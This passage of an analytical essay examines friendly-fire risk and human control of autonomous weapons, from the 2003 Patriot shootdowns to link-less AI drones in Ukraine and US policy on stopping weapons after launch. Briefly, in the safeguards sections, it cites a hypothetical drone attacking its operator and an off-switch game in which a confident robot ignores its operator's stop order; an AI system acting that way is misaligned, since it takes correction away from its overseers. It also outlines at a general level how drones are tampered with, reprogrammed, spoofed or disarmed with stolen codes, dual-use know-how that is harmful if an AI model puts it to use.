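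On April 2, a ballistic missile appeared to be heading for American troops near Karbala, in central Iraq. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", wanting to prepare for an attack and decide afterwards whether to fire. But the Patriot launchers were in automatic mode and only the standby setting was holding the missiles back, so the first available launcher fired. There was no Iraqi missile. The Patriots hit a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

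US Central Command gave a somewhat different account in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's reports made the others more confident. In the Post's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the findings, in which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were then launched. That fits Hawley's account, in which an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

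The accounts still disagree about what was on the screen. Hawley attributes the missile track to radar interference and thinks the Patriot missile, finding nothing where its target should have been, locked onto the nearest aircraft. According to Ding, Patriot radars placed close together could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, both accounts may be partly right, since the F/A-18 could have caused the false track without anyone mistaking the jet itself for a missile. Scharre wrote in 2016 that Army investigators still didn't know why the missile had homed in on the jet.

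### Automation bias

In the Tornado case, a person had to approve the attack and did. Psychologists call this kind of error automation bias, which *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) defines as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". People stop checking the machine's output and follow all its recommendations. When operators behave this way, the software effectively selects the targets, even if the weapon is classed as semi-autonomous.

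The Army had taught the Patriot crews this habit. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which it believed the Patriot had done very well, it trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question. It also cut their training and put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not have been in charge of such a deadly weapon. Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an officer on the investigating team told him years later that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

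Training also has limits. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then recognizing within seconds that the machine is wrong, especially if it has nearly always been right. Hawley came to think that it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

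Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, left most operator feedback until the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Testers had already found that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody fixed the problem or included it in training. On this view, even better-trained operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the software. I find this persuasive for the Tornado, where the Patriot crew had a minute to decide and a screen that showed a missile, but less so for the F/A-18, where knowing what "ready" meant in automatic mode would probably have prevented the launch.

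The Army board wanted to reprimand the battalion officer because he hadn't aborted the attack after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command took no disciplinary action. The more important change was that crews had to accept the system could be wrong. They now practise questioning its classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

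After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule practically took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came that the Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much the safer rule would have weakened missile defence.

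Rushed training and equipment failures are still dangerous together. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and its two aviators ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of both problems.

### How often this happens

American Patriot missile systems fired on 11 occasions during the 2003 invasion. Nine times they fired at Iraqi missiles, probably successfully each time. The other two firings killed friendly airmen, an error rate of 18 percent, which Army investigators called unacceptable. Ding also counts the F-16 incident, which raises the rate to three out of 12, or 25 percent, although the Patriot didn't fire in that incident.

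The two shootdowns were rare relative to the number of chances the Patriots had to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and that some 60 Patriot units could have observed those aircraft millions of times.

| Two shootdowns compared with | Rate |
|---|---|
| 11 occasions on which American Patriots fired | 18% |
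| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Millions of observations of friendly aircraft | About 1 in a million, or lower |

The first figure is so bad mainly because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had stopped them all while making the same two mistakes, only 0.2 percent of their attacks would have been wrong, even with the same software. With only nine missiles, keeping that share to 1 percent would have required no more than about one mistake per 450,000 friendly flights. Designers had built the automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, but the Army used it when almost everything in the air was friendly.

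Two events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if we treat the sorties as independent, the true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000. And the batteries changed their procedures between the two shootdowns, so each involved a slightly different system.

We also hear about only some of the failures. Britain held its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado and published a summary because the crew was British. The Defense Science Board's full study is classified. Near misses mostly leave no public record, though Hawley heard of several from the 1991 war. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen similar false missiles before the invasion and that nobody had warned the other crews. The public might never have heard of the S-70 crash if it had happened a few dozen kilometres farther east, in Russian-held territory.

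Counting wrong attacks also leaves out the times when a weapon should have fired and didn't. On February 25, 1991, the same day that the Missouri was hit, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, more than died in both Patriot shootdowns in 2003. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours. Its clock counted tenths of a second, which a computer can't store exactly in binary, and each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After 3.6 million ticks the error was 0.34 seconds, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres, so the radar searched the wrong place and the battery didn't fire. Engineers already had a fix, but it hadn't reached the battery.

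The journalist Craig Whitlock counted more than 400 serious accidents with large, remotely operated American military drones between 2001 and 2014, none of which killed anyone. But the drones spent most of their time over remote areas or enemy territory, while the Patriots sat under the coalition's own flight paths, so the absence of deaths doesn't show that losing control of a drone is much safer than trusting a Patriot. A fair comparison would need cases of armed drones losing their links above friendly troops, and very few are known.

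## Whether removing the radio link lowers or raises the risk

Removing a drone's radio prevents an enemy from sending it forged commands, but also prevents its owner from ordering it to turn back. Near friendly troops, this usually raises the risk, because there is no confirmed case of an enemy turning a hijacked weapon on its owner, while crews and automatic systems have mistaken friends for enemies many times. The case for removing the radio is stronger if jamming would block the order to turn back anyway, or if the drone searches far from any friendly soldier.

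| Cause of harm to its own side | What removing the link does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else commands it | Prevents takeover in flight | Tampering before launch, capture and reprogramming |
| It malfunctions | Ends failures that start with a lost signal | Every other fault, with nobody able to correct it in flight |
| It takes friend for foe | Removes the person who could check the target | Classifier errors, decoys, false sensor data |
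| It pursues a goal that its operators stand in the way of | Leaves no veto to evade in flight | A wrong objective that nobody can interrupt |

If nobody could veto a strike in flight, Hamilton's imaginary drone would gain nothing by attacking its operator, but the army couldn't stop it if its objective were wrong in some other way. A small drone with one warhead still has little "damage potential," as Scharre calls it.

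### Ways to turn a drone that has no radio

Someone who can reach the drone before launch can tamper with it without using a radio link. A drone that navigates by camera carries pictures of the terrain on its route, and its software determines what kinds of object it attacks. A disloyal technician could replace the pictures to send it to the wrong place, or the software to make it attack the wrong vehicles. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists could read both the pictures and the software on a computer from a Russian drone because neither was encrypted. Changing files is harder than reading them, since a computer can reject software that lacks the maker's digital signature. But a manufacturer that left out encryption may have left out that check too.

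An enemy could also reprogram a captured drone. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. If their computers accept new files, the captor could load a different map and different targets without finding a secret key. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the computer is a consumer product that sells from $249, so the captor might buy one instead. Learning what the other drones will attack may be more useful, because the captor could then build the right decoys.

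False sensor input works on any drone that relies on a camera. The researcher Kateryna Stepanenko says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, the Russians put different paint and tyres on their aircraft to confuse recognition software. Making a drone miss this way is easier than making it attack its own side, which would require the enemy to make that side's vehicles look hostile or lead the drone to the wrong place.

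False satellite signals, which helped send dozens of Russian drones into Belarus, wouldn't mislead a drone that navigates only by the terrain below it, but bad weather might. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in which light rain blurred an attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it corrected itself. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 30 kilometres in that time, enough to cross a front line and start searching over its own troops.

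### How jamming pushed both armies toward autonomy

Ukraine and Russia jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. In 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers were along the front line rather than near the targets, so it was hard to stay connected to a drone even at launch (Stepanenko, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, 2025).

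Fibre-optic drones were the simplest answer to jamming. They trail a thin cable that carries the video and the commands, so jammers don't affect them and nobody can forge a command by radio. Russian forces began to get a real advantage from them in mid-2024. A cable is safer for the owner than a radio or no link at all, because the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. But the cable adds weight, can catch on trees and limits the drone's range.

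In 2025 Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, and it relied on them more after its troops lost access to Starlink in February 2026. A mesh helps commands get around jamming, but each relay is another radio that an intruder could try to break into.

With last-mile autonomy, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works. The software stores what the object looks like, finds it in each frame and steers toward it, so the drone can finish the attack after the link fails. A Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025, as McAuliffe recounts in *Lethal algorithms*.

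The software can lose the target it has locked onto. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If a friendly truck had been where the debris was, the drone would have hit it, even though its operator had chosen the right target.

Armies accept such errors because the drones hit their targets much more often. CSIS research, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, found that last-mile guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that hits with AI guidance had grown tenfold since the start of the year, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

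Better record-keeping may explain part of that increase. Ukrainian units log their missions in software called Mission Control, and over the same nine months the number logged each month rose from about 196,000 to more than 1.8 million, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). If the ministry counted AI-guided hits from those logs, increased logging alone could have produced a roughly ninefold rise. The ministry also says that a person decides when to use the technology, so its figure mostly measures the growth of semi-autonomous weapons.

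The ministry's trial shows how briefly such a drone flies without supervision. Each drone had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. A friendly vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 220 metres in that time, so it would be in danger only if it were already close to the target. If the drone searched by itself for 20 minutes, the same vehicle could arrive from 13 kilometres away.

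### The trial near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a report made public a Ukrainian trial held about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without human approval, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said of the area the drones search, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him and puts the deaths at two or more.

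Kyiv has not confirmed the trial. McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because some reports describe them as pre-programmed. But if Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the drones did not need to tell Russians from Ukrainians, and Ukrainian soldiers were safe only outside the attack area. Software of that period probably couldn't have told the two sides apart. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that Ukrainian systems could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

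### The drone that missed a gas station

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Operators launched about six small fixed-wing drones toward a gas station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had cameras but no antennas and transmitted no radio signals. One of them, probably heading for the station's propane tanks, failed to get around a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

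A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a fixed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code on the drone's consumer Nvidia computer is stronger evidence, since Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, pointed to these "pretrained target categories" in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots*. The published accounts leave some doubt about whether the computer came from the drone that killed the three people or from a similar one, and the New York Times did not show the fatal drone's wreckage.

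The error seems to have been in the flying rather than the targeting. The software was probably looking for what its operators wanted it to find, and the drone might have hit the same wall even if a person had chosen the target. But a pilot with working video might have seen the building or the people and turned away. The attack shows how a drone without a link can kill people when something goes wrong in the last seconds of flight, but it gives little evidence of how often such software mistakes one kind of object for another.

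The drone attacked the area its operators had sent it to, and its victims were civilians on the other side, so this was not a case of a weapon turning on its operators. It presumably also crossed Russian positions on the way without attacking them. It could do this without recognising Russian soldiers because it was supposed to pick a target only as it approached the gas station.

### Keeping drones away from friendly troops

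Distance is the most reliable protection. Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, far from its own front-line units. In Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026), the weapons analyst Nick Brown explained that Ukraine can also send its Hornet drones toward a general area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto Russian military targets.

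But civilians may be most at risk where friendly troops are safest. Before the Hornet attacks, the Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine would not let its deep-strike drones choose targets any time soon, because the drones spent so long over Russian cities.

Closer to the front, Ukrainian operators use Mission Control to plan flights and avoid friendly fire. This can keep a drone away from a known friendly trench, but not from a friendly truck that takes a wrong turn after launch. In May 2025, according to Stepanenko, Russia was flying a swarm of six drones with different-coloured wings so that they could recognise one another, but the colours would not help them recognise Russian soldiers on the ground.

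Armies already manage mines, which have no radio link, in much the same way. They record where they have laid them and keep their own people out. Ukrainian drone operators logged nearly 370,000 mine-laying missions between March and October 1, 2026. A mine can stay dangerous for years after the army has lost the map, while a drone's battery soon runs out. But a lost drone may carry its warhead into an area that the map marks as safe, whereas a mine normally stays where it was laid.

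People who spoke to Euromaidan Press were uneasy about autonomous drones because of false positives and friendly fire, though the article describes no actual incident. But a lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety. According to Small Wars Journal, drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Without such records, a unit that lost a vehicle to its own side's drone could easily blame the enemy.

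### One drone over a front line

Suppose a drone with one warhead spends 20 minutes searching for armoured vehicles in a patch of enemy ground that contains three enemy ones. Five minutes into the search, two friendly armoured vehicles get lost and drive in, and headquarters notices. The drone's software recognises armoured vehicles but cannot distinguish friendly ones from enemy ones, and it attacks the first one it finds. If it is equally likely to find any of the five first, the chance that it attacks a friendly vehicle is 40 percent.

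What happens next depends on whether the drone has a link and on what its designers told it to do if the link fails.

| Design | Link works | Enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Lands or crashes when it loses the link | Operator calls it back | No attack, but the army loses the drone |
| Finishes an attack on a target the operator has already chosen | Operator calls it back | Danger only if it loses its lock or friendly vehicles are beside the target |
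| Searches by itself when it loses the link | Operator calls it back | 40 percent chance of hitting a friendly vehicle |
| Has no link | Not applicable | 40 percent, with or without jamming |

In the third design, an enemy can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one without breaking any code, because the drone switches automatically when its radio link is jammed. An enemy who saw the two lost vehicles might jam the link on purpose.

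With the fourth design, headquarters can't call the drone, but it can still radio the vehicles to leave. This works only if the message gets through, and the crews may not know which way is out.

The third and fourth designs can also be compared over many flights. Suppose friendly vehicles stray into the search area on 1 flight in 1,000, and jamming blocks the order to turn back 70 percent of the time. The link then saves a friendly vehicle on 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.00012 of flights, or about 1 in 8,300. Removing the link would make the army safer only if enemies would otherwise take over the drone and turn it on its owner more often than this.

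Radio-controlled drones are almost certainly hijacked and turned on their own side in fewer than 1 in 8,300 flights. Ukrainian drone operators logged more than 3 million strike missions between March and October 1, 2026. Even if ten of those had ended with a hijacked drone attacking Ukrainian troops and gone unreported, the rate would be only about 1 in 300,000. Some drones fly on cables, so the rate per radio-controlled flight would be somewhat higher, but still well below 1 in 8,300.

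If heavier jamming blocks the order 99 percent of the time, the link saves a friendly vehicle on only 1 flight in 250,000, which is close to the imagined rate of takeover. If the drone searches a hundred miles behind enemy lines, where no friendly vehicle can get lost, the link saves none. The figure of 1 stray in 1,000 flights is invented, and a commander with a quiet front and good maps might have far fewer strays. But the example suggests that armies remove the link mainly because jamming has already made it nearly useless, and much less because they fear hijacking.

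### Uncrewed jets that fly with fighter pilots

The most expensive new designs keep the link and add autonomy. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is building uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force ordered two competing models into production, the General Atomics YFQ-42A and the Anduril YFQ-44A. It wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. In October an F-22 fighter pilot gave a YFQ-44A general tactical instructions in flight, and its software determined how to carry them out, according to Hindustan Times.

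An enemy who got into the link could try to give those instructions himself. He might not need to aim the jet's weapons, because the jet's software would do much of the flying. The software could also misread a target or fail, as it could in a drone with no link. A pilot who notices the problem can intervene, though he has his own aircraft to fly and may be in combat.

The pilot is also much closer to the weapon than a Reaper crew in a ground station is to its drone. If an uncrewed jet goes out of control, the pilot supervising it may be in the nearest friendly aircraft. But the short distance may also make the radio link harder to jam.

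The jets' software is interchangeable. The YFQ-44A has switched in mid-flight between programs from two companies, Shield AI and Anduril. Running different programs on different jets would make it less likely that a single flaw would make them all fail together, but each supplier and each update also gives someone another chance to tamper with the software before take-off.

The Air Force describes the first jets it received as semi-autonomous, and according to Small Wars Journal, the programme is meant to leave the final decision to use force with a person. A jet that follows this rule can't open fire on a new target while its link is jammed. In Ukraine, jamming has already led both armies to test drones that can attack new targets without a link. The Air Force could give its jets this ability with a software update, and would then have fully autonomous weapons flying beside its own pilots.

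## Whether operators can keep the power to stop the weapon

Once a weapon is on its way, its operators can stop it by sending an order or rely on a limit that engineers built in, such as a timer. Operators can use an order to respond to something nobody foresaw, such as two friendly vehicles taking a wrong turn, but only if the order reaches the weapon. A built-in limit works even under heavy jamming, but only in situations its designers planned for. Armies can combine the two, since each covers only some causes of harm.

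| Safeguard | What it mainly protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Someone else commanding the weapon | A stolen key, or a disloyal operator with a genuine one |
| Preset behaviour when the link drops | A malfunction that starts with a lost signal | False position data, or an enemy who jams the link to trigger it |
| Limits on area and time | Every cause, by capping the harm | A false position, or friendly troops inside the area |
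| Friend-or-foe identification | Mistaking a friend for an enemy | A broken or missing transponder |
| Self-destruction or disabling | Capture, and weapons that outlast their mission | A charge that doesn't go off, or goes off too early |
| Coded or two-person release | Thieves, traitors and captors | Codes handed out early, or two people misled by the same screen |

If the weapon's goals conflict with its operators' goals, only the limits on area and time offer much protection, and only if the software that plans the mission can't change them. Engineers could put the timer on a separate circuit that cuts power to the trigger and accepts no instructions from the main computer.

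### How the safeguards work

The codes that let a drone reject forged commands also protect the order to stop, but they do not protect against a sender who has a genuine key.

A drone that loses its link might circle, climb in search of a better signal, land, or fly home. Flying home saves an expensive aircraft but brings an armed and possibly faulty machine back over its owners. The drone's software can make this safer by switching off the firing circuit when the link drops and keeping it off until an operator reconnects. Landing at once avoids the flight back but may let the enemy capture the drone.

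Software can limit a weapon to an area by comparing the weapon's calculated position with a boundary on a map and blocking any attack outside it. If a false satellite signal makes a drone calculate its position as 10 kilometres east of the real one, the permitted area on the ground shifts 10 kilometres west, perhaps onto trenches held by the drone's own side. A timer that runs on a clock inside the drone is harder to fool. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour with a ten-minute timer can't attack anything more than about 15 kilometres from where the timer started, even if it miscalculates its position.

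In friend-or-foe identification, the weapon or its radar transmits a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder computes the reply with a shared secret key. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, as the loss of the British Tornado showed in 2003. There were more than 4,000 coalition flights for every Iraqi missile, so if transponders had failed on 1 percent of flights, about 40 friendly flights would have been unable to reply for each missile. On the ground, few soldiers or trucks carry transponders, partly because an enemy might use the reply to find them.

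Self-destruction has a longer legal history than the other safeguards. A 1996 amendment to a protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty behind the Geneva talks, set failure limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail 1 time in 100 and still meet that limit, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The same standard would allow up to 10 live weapons among 10,000 lost drones, but a flaw that affected both mechanisms could leave far more.

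A drone that is about to fall into enemy hands can also erase its keys and software. Erasing them is safer for the people who service the drone than fitting it with an explosive charge, but it leaves the warhead for the captor to reuse.

### The locks on American nuclear weapons

The best-known model for coded release is the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because some of the weapons were on allied aircraft with very few American guards nearby. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes. The people who look after the weapon don't have the code, so a thief, a mutinous unit or an ally who seizes it can't simply set it off.

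An army could lock its drones the same way and keep the release codes at headquarters. This would help stop captors and disloyal crews from using the drones, but it would not stop a president planning a self-coup, who would have the codes, or an officer who enters the right code because his screen shows a friendly jet as a missile.

The people who design nuclear weapons want them always to work when the president orders it and never to work otherwise. A lock that helps prevent unauthorized use can also hinder an authorized launch. Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman missile officer in the 1970s, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for those missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the officers responsible for the lock defeated it themselves because they feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized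 one.

Drone units would have a stronger reason to do the same, because they attack constantly. At the rate Ukrainian operators logged strike missions in 2026, an army would fly about 14,000 a day. If an officer spent 30 seconds releasing each drone, the work would take about 117 hours a day. That would require 15 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large army could provide. Getting the code to the drone through jamming would be harder. A crew could enter it just before take-off, but the lock would then protect drones only in storage, not in flight.

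### A stop order that the enemy can also send

A stop order has to reach the weapon every time its owner needs it, which is a reason to keep the message simple and let many people send it over many channels. But each extra person or channel gives an enemy another chance to obtain the order. An enemy who had it could disarm the whole fleet in the middle of a battle without having to aim or steer anything. The attackers who disabled the KA-SAT modems in 2022 needed only access to the proper channel.

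Suppose three officers each hold a different stop code. When a weapon goes wrong, each officer has a 90 percent chance of being able to send his code, and each code has a 1 percent chance of having been stolen by an enemy. If all these chances are independent, the number of codes the weapon requires determines how likely the officers are to be able to stop it, and how likely an enemy is.

| Codes required | Chance that the owner can stop the weapon | Chance that an enemy can stop it |
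|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two codes makes theft a hundred times less likely to succeed, but the owner then fails to stop the weapon about 1 time in 36 instead of 1 in 1,000. Collecting a second code also takes time, so a gun turret that attacks a new target every four seconds needs a button that one person can press. If the button is on the turret or on a wire, an enemy has to get very close to use it, but the operator does too.

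Launching an American Minuteman missile normally takes two crews in separate underground centres, but one crew can send a command to inhibit a launch it considers unauthorised. This suits nuclear missiles because on nearly every day a mistaken stop would do almost no harm, whereas mistakenly stopping drones that are defending a trench could let the enemy take it.

Digital signatures can prevent an enemy who captures one drone from using what it stores to stop the others. Each drone checks orders with a public key, which can't be used to sign them. To forge a stop order, the enemy would have to steal the private key from headquarters. An army could limit the damage from such a theft by giving each brigade its own key, but then it would need several orders to stop every drone.

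If the weapon stops whenever it loses the signal, an enemy can disarm the fleet by jamming it, without needing any key. If the weapon carries on, jamming can keep a faulty one attacking by blocking the order to stop. One compromise is a permission that expires. Headquarters sends each drone a signed message that allows it to attack for five minutes, and keeps renewing it while all is well. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone whose link fails just after a renewal can fly 7.5 kilometres before it has to stop attacking, and an enemy may have to jam it for the full five minutes to disarm it. Permissions that last twenty minutes would make the fleet harder to disarm, but a faulty drone could keep attacking for 30 kilometres. An army could use short permissions near its own troops and long ones far behind enemy lines.

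The stop order could also make drones hold fire for ten minutes instead of shutting them down. An enemy who stole it would then have to keep sending it, and the owner might notice and change the keys, though ten minutes could still be enough for an assault.

All of this assumes that the weapon's software carries out the stop order. In the off-switch game, a robot that was very sure of its target often did better by its own estimate when it didn't wait for its operator, so it would be wise to connect the stop order to the separate firing circuit as well.

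### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy has treated takeover and accidental attack as separate dangers since 2012. In that year's version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense required weapons to be robust enough to minimise both unintended attacks and "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers more broadly to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which includes an enemy who jams or deceives a weapon without controlling it.

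In other places the Department of Defense made the wording less strict. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons met the standard, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". A new glossary passage defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The new wording is more honest, because no testing can ensure that a weapon never fails, but it leaves officials to decide how much friendly fire is acceptable.

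The 2012 directive also had a rule, missing from the 2023 text, that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must be unable to select and attack new targets by itself if it lost communications. Under the ordinary approval process, this ruled out a drone that starts searching for targets alone when an enemy jams its link. Omitting the rule has a limited effect because senior officials could already approve exceptions under the old text, and the 2023 text generally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon with any autonomous mode before formal development and again before fielding.

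The 2023 directive limits both how long an attack can take and where it can happen, while the earlier version limited only the time. A weapon that can't finish within both limits has to break off or get further input from an operator. Before fielding a weapon, officials also have to verify that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly and that someone will monitor the weapon in use.

None of this requires that a person be able to stop every weapon after launch. The directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one that a person can stop, but it does not require all autonomous weapons to be supervised. Its AI principles do include the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. It isn't clear how an AI weapon with no link to its operators would satisfy that principle, except perhaps with a timer.

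Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't use that phrase. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that it requires human judgment over the use of force, but not a human in the loop. Someone has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

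The exemptions are more troubling for the safety of a weapon's own side. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, provided they select equipment and not people as targets. A crewed aircraft counts as equipment. The Patriot in automatic mode and the Phalanx fit this exemption, and they are the types of weapon with the clearest public record of hitting friendly forces. These weapons still have to pass ordinary testing, and defenders under missile attack can't wait for approval of each shot. But the exemption is based on the weapon's defensive purpose, and the Patriots that killed three airmen in 2003 were being used defensively. The 2023 text added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

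The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, though it welcomed the new design constraints. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check how officials use these powers.

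Other Pentagon guidelines on AI carry less weight because they come from a memo, not a formal instruction, although the Pentagon has signalled that project teams should follow them. KJZZ reported that four of the ten project officials in the Government Accountability Office's October survey said their requirements didn't align with those guidelines. Defense Secretary Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

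### NSPM-11 and the missing update

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 requires military AI to be steerable and controllable. The White House defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Steering is the part that addresses a conflict of goals, and it happens largely before use, through training and instructions. Control addresses malfunctions and misidentification if someone notices them in time.

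A hijacked drone could still be steerable and controllable by the hijacker. The memorandum addresses this with a separate requirement that AI respect the chain of command, which it defines as a properly designated line of people exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". That definition excludes a thief and, in theory, a president staging a coup. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that nobody has settled who has the authority to decide what is lawful.

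The memorandum's ban on disabling military AI covers adversaries as well as suppliers, and agencies have to enforce it "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company from switching something off, but the company would still be able to do it. As long as SpaceX runs the satellites, it can stop carrying a drone's signals. If a supplier repeatedly breaks the policy, the government can punish it by cancelling its contracts, but replacing them could take months.

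Supporters of the ban also rarely mention that it could delay an urgent shutdown. If a classifier starts marking friendly trucks as hostile, the company that wrote it may be the first to find out. Without its own switch, the company has to persuade the Pentagon to act while the weapons are still in use. An emergency telephone line and an officer with the authority to approve a shutdown would solve most of this problem, and would be safer for the army than leaving the switch with the company.

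The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to update Directive 3000.09 passed on September 3. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an update, and the January 2023 text is still the latest available, so any changes are unknown. The Pentagon could have finished the update in private, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to choose the first permanent commander of its Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7.

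Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona who fought in Iraq as a Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians. The host country might then close its bases to the United States, which could help the enemy more than destroying the weapon would.

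Congress may write stricter rules itself. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe manual control, according to Arms Control Today. Read literally, the bill would rule out a drone with no link to an operator. Requiring a channel for manual control would reduce the danger from accidents, but an enemy could try to break into that channel, which would somewhat increase the danger from takeover. Based on the record so far, the benefit outweighs the added risk near friendly troops.

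The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could be very useful because little is known about how often these weapons nearly hit their own side. But the House version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, and the administration has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee testing.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

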